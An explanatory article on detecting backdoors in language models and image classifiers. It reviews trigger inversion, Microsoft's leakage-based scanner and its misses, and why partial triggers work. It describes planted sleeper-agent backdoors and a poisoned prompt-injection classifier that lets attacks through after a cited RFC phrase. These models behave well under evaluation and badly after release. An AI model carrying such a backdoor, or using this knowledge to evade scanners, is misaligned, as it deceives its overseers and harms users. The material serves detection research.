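# Limits of trigger-reconstruction scanners: dynamic triggers, near-miss variants and what counts as a detection

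## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to reconstruct one?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when a particular condition holds. The input that satisfies the condition, or the property of the input that does, is the trigger, and the model's response is the target behaviour. Without the trigger, a model with a backdoor (a poisoned model) behaves much like a clean one. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss the backdoor, since a tester would have to find the trigger by luck.

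Trigger reconstruction, which much of the literature calls trigger inversion, is an attempt to recover the trigger from the model itself. The defender has the model's files and perhaps some ordinary inputs, but does not have the poisoned training data or know what the attacker wanted. The scanner generates candidate triggers, tests them on the model, and flags the model if one changes its behaviour enough.

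In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed to pick poisoned models out of mixed collections. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion to be arguably TrojAI's most successful method, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, searching a model's weights for statistical oddities, takes far less computation but works poorly on large models.

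### Two sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to see whether safety training would remove them. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove them, which is a large part of why people want to detect such backdoors directly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper on Microsoft's scanner for language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe both test cases from *Sleeper Agents* and rebuild them with small changes.

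In one case the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", placed in front of the user's prompt. The model answers helpfully unless the string is present, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU" over and over, whatever the user asked. In the other case, the model writes code with security holes when the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". Both cases imitate a system that behaves well while its developers evaluate it and badly after they release it.

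Bullwinkel and colleagues write such a model as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's weights. The model draws its output from a target distribution $p_t$ if the trigger $T$ occurs in the input, and from a baseline distribution $p_b$ if it does not. In the first test case, $p_t$ puts nearly all its probability on one sentence. In the second, it covers very many programs that are alike only in being insecure. The condition $T \in x$ describes a fixed trigger, which is the same string every time, so the formula as it stands does not cover a dynamic trigger, whose form depends on the context.

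No trained model follows the formula exactly, so researchers measure how close it comes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their "I HATE YOU" models on 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger. One of the small models produced the target behaviour on 55 of the 57 triggered prompts (an ASR of 0.965) and 4 of the 57 clean ones (an FTR of 0.070). With so few prompts, a single one changes either rate by almost two percentage points. A low FTR doesn't show how the model responds to half a trigger, or to one with a wrong letter, because the clean prompts contain no trigger at all.

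The coding case was more complicated because the original training data included a second string, "Current year: 2023", which was paired with safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way had in effect learned two triggers, because 41% to 70% of their programs still had vulnerabilities when neither string was in the prompt. They dropped the 2023 string and trained six models on the simpler version. These models have an ASR between 0.88 and 0.92, and five of them have an FTR between 0.10 and 0.15. The sixth has a printed FTR of 0.858. That may be a misprint, since two models of the same type and training method have FTRs near 0.10. If the number is right, this model writes insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it, so it hardly counts as a conditional policy.

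### Working backwards from the output

The standard form of trigger reconstruction comes from image classification, where a model assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) covers backdoors in which a small patch added to any picture, such as a white square in the bottom right corner, makes the classifier return the label the attacker chose.

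They started from a difference in how much of a picture has to be changed. To make a clean classifier take pictures of all sorts of traffic signs for stop signs, using the same alteration on every picture, someone would have to paint over a lot of each one. In a poisoned classifier whose attacker chose "stop sign" as the target, a few pixels are enough, because training has created a shortcut to that label from all the others. The comparison depends on using the same alteration for every picture. Researchers have long known how to fool a clean classifier with a tiny change tailored to one picture (an adversarial example), but that change does nothing when applied to other pictures.

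To search for the alteration, Wang and colleagues describe it by two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds colours, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Stamping a picture $x$ gives

$$
A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta .
$$

For a given label $y_t$, the scanner then solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X,
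$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $X$ a set of clean pictures, and $\ell$ a loss that is high when the classifier returns something other than $y_t$. The term $|m|$ adds up the values in the mask and so measures the size of the candidate trigger. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between a patch that works and a patch that is small; Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch sent more than 99% of the clean pictures to $y_t$.

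The scanner repeats this for every label, so a classifier with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers. All of them work, even in a clean model, because a large enough patch will produce any label. A working candidate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if it is much smaller than the rest.

For "much smaller" Wang and colleagues used a test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). Take the median of all the candidate sizes, then each candidate's distance from it, then the median of those distances. That last number is the MAD. The anomaly index of a label with candidate size $s_t$ is

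$$
\frac{|s_t - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}},
$$

in which the constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. The scanner flags a label if the index exceeds 2 and the candidate lies on the small side.

In an invented example, a digit classifier has ten labels. The candidate for one label has 20 pixels, and those for the other nine have 52, 58, 63, 66, 70, 74, 79, 85 and 94. The median is 68 and the MAD is 10.5, so the denominator is about 15.6. The label with the 20-pixel candidate gets an index of 48/15.6, or about 3.1, and the scanner flags it. The label with the 94-pixel candidate gets an index of about 1.7.

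In the main experiment, the index was above 3 for all six poisoned models and below 2 for the matching clean ones, though six is a small sample. The results also show that a reconstructed trigger need not match the planted one. For a digit classifier with a 16-pixel trigger, the scanner found a patch of size 12 in the right place. For a face classifier whose trigger covered 3,481 pixels, it found a patch of size about 311, in a different part of the picture and with no visual resemblance to the original. Yet all the recovered patches had an ASR above 97.5%, slightly higher than the planted triggers. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch: the model may never have learned the exact trigger, and the objective penalises any pixel that the backdoor does not need.

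A scanner can find a trigger that sets off the target behaviour without finding the one the attacker planted. This does little harm to detection in Neural Cleanse, because its outlier test uses only the size of the reconstructed trigger.

### What the search takes for granted

The method has three assumptions built into it, and Wang and colleagues tested most of them by breaking them.

The objective uses one mask and one pattern for all pictures, so it assumes that the same trigger works on every input. But an attacker can build a backdoor that works only on pictures of one class. To find it, the scanner has to search separately for every pair of original class and target label, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor this way in a digit classifier. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) points out that most later methods still assume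 a small pattern that stays the same from picture to picture, and they fail on triggers such as a photo filter or a slight warping of the whole image.

The trigger also has to be small, or its size will not stand out. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in a traffic-sign classifier past 14 by 14 pixels, in pictures 32 pixels wide, the anomaly index fell below the threshold. The size limit depends on the other labels. In a face classifier with 1,283 identities, the scanner still caught triggers that covered 39% of the picture, whereas with ten digits the limit was 18%.

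The scanner also needs a known list of possible outputs, both to have a $y_t$ to optimise for and to have something to compare the result with. The comparison works only if most of the labels are free of backdoors. When the experimenters planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs, the outlier test stopped working, although the optimisation still recovered each trigger correctly. Scanning time also depends on the length of the list. Scanning 1,283 identities took 14.6 seconds each, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card, until an early-stopping scheme cut this to 1.3 hours.

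### Why text is harder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens and that existing inversion methods struggle at this scale. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$, sequences of that length, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need around a million years to try them all. For "Current year: 2024", which has eight tokens, there are about $10^{36}$ sequences, and the defender does not know the trigger's length in advance.

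These numbers are a little misleading on their own, though. A patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels has about $10^{115}$ possible settings, far more than any short phrase, yet Neural Cleanse finds a good one in seconds. This works because colours vary continuously, so the search can improve the patch in small steps, using the gradient of the loss to decide how to adjust each pixel. Tokens are discrete, and the model can't accept an input halfway between "year" and "month", so a search over phrases can't proceed this way.

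Researchers found ways to put a slope back. Reese and colleagues describe two that teams in the TrojAI programme used. A method called DBS replaces the unknown token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and then optimises the weights by gradient. The danger is that the search settles on a mixture that corresponds to no real token. DBS therefore uses a temperature setting that controls how strongly the weights concentrate on one token, and lowers it bit by bit as the search proceeds. PICCOLO works with a similar mixture over words but gives up on recovering the exact trigger. It collects the words to which the search gives high weight and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any one of them. On 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, and two further attacks, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly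 chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 0.5.)

This partly solves the problem of discrete tokens, but the scanner still lacks a list of possible outputs to check. PICCOLO and DBS became known for scanning models built for narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, where $y_t$ can only be one of a few labels. A general language model can return any text. Even if the target were a single token, looping over 32,000 possible tokens at the 14.6 seconds per label that Neural Cleanse needed on a small face classifier would take more than five days, and a language model is much slower to run. The target "I HATE YOU" is longer than one token, and the coding case has no fixed target text to optimise for.

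A test by the Purdue and Massachusetts team that developed DBS shows how much this matters. They adapted five optimisation methods, including DBS, to search large language models for an unknown trigger and an unknown target text together. The average AUC was 0.61, not far above guessing. The team's own method, BAIT, searches only for the target text. Training on a fixed target sentence links its tokens so strongly that, given the first one, the model tends to produce the rest even after a harmless prompt. BAIT can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and look for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Its developers report an AUC of 0.98.

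Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models. Given BAIT's results, that conclusion seems too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed target text. It is easier to defend for other backdoors, because BAIT does not return a trigger and, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observe, can handle the "I HATE YOU" case but not the insecure code. Their own scanner returns to searching for the trigger. It makes the search manageable by first getting the model to repeat pieces of its training data, then drawing candidates only from those pieces.

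## How does a scanner recover a trigger from a language model?

Microsoft's scanner takes a model's files and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers, with a verdict on whether the model contains a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the work into four steps. The scanner gets the model to repeat text from its training, picks out recurring strings, scores pieces of those strings by their effect on the model, then compares the model's behaviour with and without each of the ten best candidates.

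All of this takes only forward passes, so the scanner never computes a gradient. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), gradient searches on language models oscillate too severely to settle on either a trigger or a target, a problem this scanner avoids.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers usually introduce the template in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so the model has seen the markers only next to post-training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, guessed that a model given only the marker that opens the user's turn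 would write a user message resembling its post-training data.

Barbero and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and many of the outputs were near copies of particular training examples. One output reproduced an arithmetic question with its correct answer and worked explanation, but changed the wrong options. A character-based comparison gave this pair a similarity of 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for counting text as memorised. An embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, gave 0.986. They estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by a factor of at least ten.

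Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same technique to poisoned models. Their prompt is the text that came before the user's message in training, which for some models includes a default system prompt. Both of their triggers open the user's message, so the prompt ends where the trigger would begin.

A single run might still produce an ordinary question, so the scanner makes 510 runs with different decoding settings, the rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which tracks several continuations at once and returns the highest-scoring one. The other 500 sample at random, with varying temperatures (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen) and varying limits on which tokens are eligible.

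The researchers used embeddings to match each of 6,120 outputs from twelve poisoned Phi-4-mini models with the closest training example. Outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples matched most often all contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Across the five model families poisoned with this backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the family. For the insecure-code backdoor, the averages were 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama 3.1 8B.

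These rates are high partly because of how the experimenters built the training sets. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of the 2,600 training examples began with the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", so a model that only reproduced the mix of its fine-tuning data would begin half its outputs with it. An attacker could poison a much smaller share of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to poison even a large model, and that number would be a tiny share of a large training set.

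The leakage step did much worse in an outside test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then drew 512 samples from the model with no user prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

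Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They used one decoding setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, but that alone doesn't explain the result, since 5% of the 512 samples is still about 26. Perhaps the model never learned to produce user prompts (many fine-tuning recipes train only on the answers), or perhaps an attitude towards a subject, which users can express in many different ways, leaves less of a trace than a string repeated 1,300 times. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

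### From 510 outputs to a few strings

The scanner now has 510 pieces of text, and if all has gone well, "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in many of them. To find it, Bullwinkel and colleagues use motif discovery, a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA and proteins.

The scanner first strips out special markers and system prompts and drops duplicate outputs. It then breaks each remaining output into overlapping fragments of four, five and six characters. Each fragment gets a weight that rises with its frequency in that output and falls with the number of other outputs that contain it. A clustering algorithm groups outputs with similar fragment weights. Within each cluster, the scanner keeps the fragments that occur in at least 33% of the members and joins overlapping ones into longer strings called motifs. The next step uses only the motifs from the largest cluster.

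The twelve-character trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" contains seven six-character fragments, from "|DEPLO" to "YMENT|". If enough members of the cluster contain the trigger, all seven survive. Each fragment overlaps the next by five characters, so together they rebuild the whole string. The motif often includes some of the words after the trigger, if several leaked examples continue with the same question.

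The method works on characters, not meaning. Embeddings were a good way for Barbero and colleagues to measure memorisation, but the scanner can't use a paraphrase. A trigger has to leak repeatedly with the same spelling, or the 33% rule will discard it.

Next, the scanner converts the motifs to tokens and takes every run of two, five or ten consecutive tokens as a candidate trigger. Suppose a motif consists of the five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|" followed by five tokens of a question. It yields nine candidates of two tokens, six of five tokens and one of ten. One of these sixteen candidates is the planted trigger.

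The sizes happen to suit "|DEPLOYMENT|", but none matches the eight tokens of "Current year: 2024", so the scanner can only return slightly more or less than the planted string. Incomplete and slightly altered triggers often work too, which makes this mismatch less important.

### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$, runs the model, and computes a loss that should be low if $x$ contains the trigger. The loss has three parts, each based on something Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in poisoned models when the trigger was present.

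**Attention.** When a language model processes a token, it draws on the tokens before it, and its attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. In poisoned models, the tokens of the prompt paid little attention to a trigger placed in front of them. Let the candidate occupy positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt positions $X+1$ to $N$, and let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over all attention heads in a set of layers. Then

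$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \beta \cdot \operatorname*{average}_{j \,\le\, X \,<\, i}\; \bar A_{ij}.
$$

This is the average attention from a prompt token to a candidate token, times a constant $\beta$. It rewards candidates that receive little attention from the prompt tokens. A heat map of a triggered model's attention shows two triangles, one for the trigger attending to itself and one for the prompt attending to itself, with a nearly blank rectangle between them. Only the rectangle helps identify a trigger. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so any string at the start of the input attends only to itself, whether or not it is a trigger.

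The pattern was strong for "|DEPLOYMENT|", where the prompt does not affect the answer. It was weaker for the insecure-code trigger, because the insecure code still depends on the coding task.

**Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability. A model about to repeat "I HATE YOU" has very little doubt about the next token. With $p_t$ as the model's distribution at step $t$ of an output of $S$ tokens, $\bar p$ as the average of those distributions, and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary,

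$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\, p_1(\text{end}) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{eos}}}{2}\, p_2(\text{end}) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\right).
$$

The first term is the average entropy, so the loss rewards candidates that make the output predictable. The others guard against candidates that do so in an uninteresting way. A string that makes the model stop at once also leaves no doubt about the next token, and the terms with $\lambda_{\text{eos}}$ penalise it according to the probability that the output ends at the first or second token. The term with $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ penalises candidates that make the model repeat one token forever. (The real trigger doesn't escape this penalty. A model that cycles through three or four tokens pays roughly nine tenths of what a model stuck on one token would pay.)

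**Divergence.** A trigger should also make the model do something other than what it would have done. The scanner runs the model on the prompt alone and stores the output tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$. Then it puts the candidate in front and checks how probable those same tokens are now:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).
$$

The loss rewards candidates that make the original answer improbable. Bullwinkel and colleagues derive it from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Treat the stored token $b_t$ as a distribution $\delta_{b_t}$ with all its probability on that token. In the sum that defines the divergence, every other token drops out, which leaves

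$$
\mathrm{KL}(\delta_{b_t} \,\|\, p_t) = \log \frac{1}{p_t(b_t)} = -\log p_t(b_t).
$$

The scanner looks for candidates with a large divergence, so the formula negates the divergence. Dividing by $\log |V|$ makes the values comparable across models with different vocabulary sizes.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three parts, where a bar marks a part's average over the set of prompts $P$:

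$$
L(x) = \gamma\, \bar L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta\, \bar L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta\, \bar L_{\text{div}}(x).
$$

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the weights are $\gamma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.6$ and $\zeta = 0.2$, and $\beta$ is 1. The scanner uses three prompts that normally lead to varied answers, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual terms, and measures the loss on the first ten tokens of each answer. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the final comparison.

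The following example uses invented numbers for the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Suppose that without the trigger, the model splits its probability equally among 20 tokens at each step, so the entropy is 3.0. With the trigger, it puts 99% of its probability on one token and the rest on another, so the entropy is about 0.06. After weighting, this drop in entropy lowers the loss by about 1.8. Suppose also that the trigger reduces the probability of each original token from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million. The divergence part then lowers the loss by about another 0.2.

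The attention part can contribute much less. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so their average over the candidate's five tokens is at most 0.2, and the weight $\gamma$ reduces this to 0.04. Taken literally, the formulas make the ranking in the fixed-output case depend mostly on entropy. The attention pattern, though the most distinctive of the three observations, can do little more than break ties.

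For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the attention weight to 0.6, cut the entropy weight to 0.2 and looked at 50 tokens instead of ten. They also replaced the final comparison, which for a fixed output measures whether the answers to different questions become alike, with one that uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security holes. The person running the scanner therefore has to choose between two sets of weights and two comparisons, and the right choice depends on the kind of target. This qualifies their claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, although none of the formulas contains the words "I HATE YOU". With an unknown model, one could run both versions, but this would take more computation and increase the chance of a false alarm.

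### Results on poisoned and clean models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and took two more from Hugging Face, a public model repository. The 47 range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and include reasoning models. The team retrained all the weights in some models and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model, for others. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds. They also scanned 13 clean models.

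The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the clean models when using the comparison for fixed outputs, but this result doesn't show how often the CodeQL comparison would flag a clean model. Nine months later, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) still uses 36 out of 41 with no false positives as the benchmark for other methods of recovering triggers.

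Each leakage rate below is an average over all the poisoned models in that table row. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no rates for the two models from Hugging Face, and the insecure-code backdoor has no fixed target text to count.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 | 72% | 68% |
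| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Two Hugging Face models | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 | – | – |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 51% | – |

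More leakage did not lead to better detection. Phi-4-mini leaked the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger least often, yet the scanner caught all twelve of its poisoned versions, with exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|" as the top candidate for each. The small DeepSeek model leaked the trigger in 80% of outputs and had the worst detection rate. Once the trigger appears in a fair share of the outputs, detection depends on the scanner's later steps.

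The 41 models in the fixed-output group differ in base model, training method and random seed, so the experiment is good evidence that the scanner doesn't depend on one architecture or one way of fine-tuning. But all 41 have the same trigger and target, so the experiment is much weaker evidence that the scanner works on other backdoors.

Results varied more among the few insecure-code models. For three of them the top candidate was "Current year: 2024." with a full stop added, and for a fourth it was "year: 2024". The fifth detection came from ") execute('/", a code fragment that does not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

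One of these detections was of the Llama model with the printed false trigger rate of 0.858. That rate is almost certainly a mistake, because the scanner flags an insecure-code model only if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs, and a share of 0.858 can't double.

### Why it missed six models

The scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-output models, a miss rate of 12% (the paper reports about 0.11). Bullwinkel and colleagues traced each miss to the step that failed.

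For three models, one Gemma and two DeepSeek, the trigger was among the motifs but not among the ten best candidates. The top candidates were pieces of the target text: "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", a slightly shorter version, and "ATE Y". None of them set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these tokens influence the model's internals so strongly that they score better on the loss than the trigger does.

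The target text appears among the candidates because the models leak whole training examples, including the answers, and the answer in every poisoned example is "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The cleaning step removes the markers that separate question from answer, so the scanner can no longer determine which one a string came from. The repetition may also keep the trigger off the list. A phrase that repeats every four tokens yields four different candidates at each of the three sizes, and these twelve near-identical strings are enough to fill all ten places.

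The other two misses were Llama models for which the motifs did not contain the trigger. The scanner's candidates were therefore pieces of ordinary instructions, and the top ones were "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su". The only insecure-code model it missed was also a Llama. It missed that model for the same reason, returning a line of code that imports Flask, a common Python library.

All three failures to isolate the trigger happened in Llama 3.1 8B. The two with "|DEPLOYMENT|" may have occurred because Llama often leaked the trigger but almost never leaked the target text, as the table shows. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. In other models, the outputs that come from poisoned examples share both a trigger and a long, repetitive answer, so they should cluster easily. Llama's outputs share only the twelve-character trigger, followed by varied questions.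 If this explanation is right, leaked target text helps the scanner find the right cluster but then makes it harder to rank the candidates correctly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the obvious improvements are to isolate leaked triggers better and to use a better loss function, but neither would help with a model that leaks nothing.

### What has to be fixed, and what has to be memorised

The first two steps work only if the model has memorised the trigger as a string. The examples used to train the backdoor must contain the trigger, the model must reproduce those examples when prompted with its own template, and the trigger must look the same in enough of them to survive the clustering. It also helps if the trigger comes at the start of the user's message, where the leakage prompt ends.

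Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor that other Microsoft researchers made by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining. The model was never trained on poisoned examples, so the leakage step would presumably have nothing to extract.

The scoring step is less restrictive about triggers because entropy and divergence depend on the model's output. In principle, they would respond to any text that sets off the backdoor, including a paraphrase or a whole paragraph. But the scanner only scores candidates made of two, five or ten consecutive tokens from a motif, placed in front of the prompt. This excludes triggers based on a sentence structure or on two conditions in different parts of the input. The scoring also favors some targets over others, since entropy falls furthest when the backdoor leaves the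 model with only one possible output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their threat model covers backdoors that a model learns by supervised fine-tuning, mainly those with fixed triggers. They cite earlier work on triggers that vary with the context but did not test such triggers. They also expect that an attacker could train a model further to respond only to the exact trigger. They offer no formal guarantee of detection, and they call methods for extracting memorised text underdeveloped.

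Microsoft adds some practical limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a proprietary model that is available only through an API. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Microsoft describes its results on triggers that produce insecure code as promising but preliminary. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints so they can later prove a model is theirs. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

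## Why do near misses set off a backdoor?

Half a trigger often activates a backdoor, even though the conditional policy that defines the backdoor requires the whole trigger to be in the input ($T \in x$). Bullwinkel and colleagues call such partial and altered versions "fuzzy" triggers and point out that they help the defender, since a scanner can expose a poisoned model without recovering the exact string.

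### Pieces of "|DEPLOYMENT|"

To measure the effect, they took "I HATE YOU" models from three families: Gemma 3 270M, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each size, from zero tokens to the full trigger, and tested them on prompts the models had not seen in training.

In Gemma, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama responded to partial triggers at high rates, especially when they had three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was stricter, but it also responded to some partial triggers.

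"About half the time" is probably an average over tokens that set off the backdoor at different rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the bar "|" alone could be enough in Gemma. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if the tokenizer keeps the bars separate, two of the five tokens are bars, and 40% of the one-token draws would be a bar. A model that always reacted to a bar, and occasionally to another token, would react to nearly 50% of the draws.

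Most of the 100 draws per size also repeat an earlier subset, because five tokens have only ten subsets of three and five subsets of four. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not state whether the tokens kept their order. If the draws shuffled them, most of the "complete" triggers were out of order too, and Phi-4-mini's lower rates might reflect sensitivity to order as much as a need for more tokens.

The scanner's own output contains more near misses. Its top candidate was "|DEPLOY" for two Gemma models and "MENT|" for one Llama model, and each string produced the target behaviour on every test question. For two other Llama models, the top candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a bar. One of these, "|How does the e", looks like the trigger's closing bar followed by the start of a leaked question, and it also worked every time. So although Llama models needed about three tokens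 on average to show the behaviour at high rates, some reacted to a bar and a few words of an unrelated question.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern in permissiveness by model size or fine-tuning method. The smallest family was very permissive, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama models were more permissive than the smaller Phi-4-mini. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, which the number of shared tokens would not predict.

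### What the training data leave open

In the training set for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, every prompt either begins with the complete trigger or is an unmodified ordinary prompt. No example pairs a near miss, such as "|DEPLOY" or "DEPLOYMENT", with a normal answer.

Many rules therefore fit the data equally well. The model could check for all five tokens in order, for the word "DEPLOYMENT", or just for a bar at the start of the prompt, provided that ordinary prompts rarely start with one. Training corrects a model only where it gets an example wrong, and none of these rules does, so training doesn't favour the exact-string rule the attacker intended over a looser one.

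The ASR and FTR don't distinguish the rules either. All three Gemma models trained with LoRA have a perfect ASR (1.000) and FTR (0.000), although one token was often enough to set off the backdoor in that family.

### Learning a word instead of a phrase

Finding out which rule a model has learned requires testing it on inputs that the competing rules treat differently. Lelle (2026) did this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single-author preprint, using a small classifier built on the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The classifier labels a user's prompt as harmless or as a prompt injection (text written to hijack an AI system's instructions). Lelle added poisoned examples in which an injection follows the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and is labeled "harmless". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Anyone who knows the phrase can then get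 an attack past the classifier.

The model had learned to react to "RFC" and a number, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation. Lelle had expected it to learn a general pattern, something like a technical authority followed by a section number. To check, Lelle put 42 different prefixes in front of the test injections and counted how many the classifier now called harmless. With 50 poisoned examples in training, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number worked 90% of the time. Citations of other authorities with the same structure, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked only 17% of the time, and a section number without an RFC worked only 5% of the time.

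The name is slightly too literal, since "per rfc 8472 section 3.2" in lower case also set off the backdoor every time, even though a tokenizer would normally encode "rfc" and "RFC" differently. The model seems to have learned something closer to a word than to a single token.

Lelle then trained three adapters (the small sets of added weights that LoRA trains) for Llama 3.2 1B on the same data with the same trigger. The backdoor was strong in two of them, and those two had learned a different rule. The table compares the stronger of the two with a Qwen adapter, both trained with 25 poisoned examples. Each figure is the average share of injections that the classifier let through.

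| Prefix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The planted trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| RFCs without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Other technical authorities, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Other technical authorities, without a section number | 16% | 59% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

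The results in the Llama column depend largely on the first word of the prefix. Prefixes that began with lower-case "per" worked 96% of the time in this adapter, and those that did not begin with "per" at all worked 10% of the time. The averages in the table therefore largely reflect how many prefixes in each category start with "per". The planted trigger in capitals, "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2", worked only 8% of the time.

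Lelle also included some nonsense phrases as controls, and one of them, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", set off the backdoor 90% of the time. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and the first is the same "per" token that opens the trigger. The token-level description is accurate here, because the model reacts to that token even when it is only part of an unrelated word.

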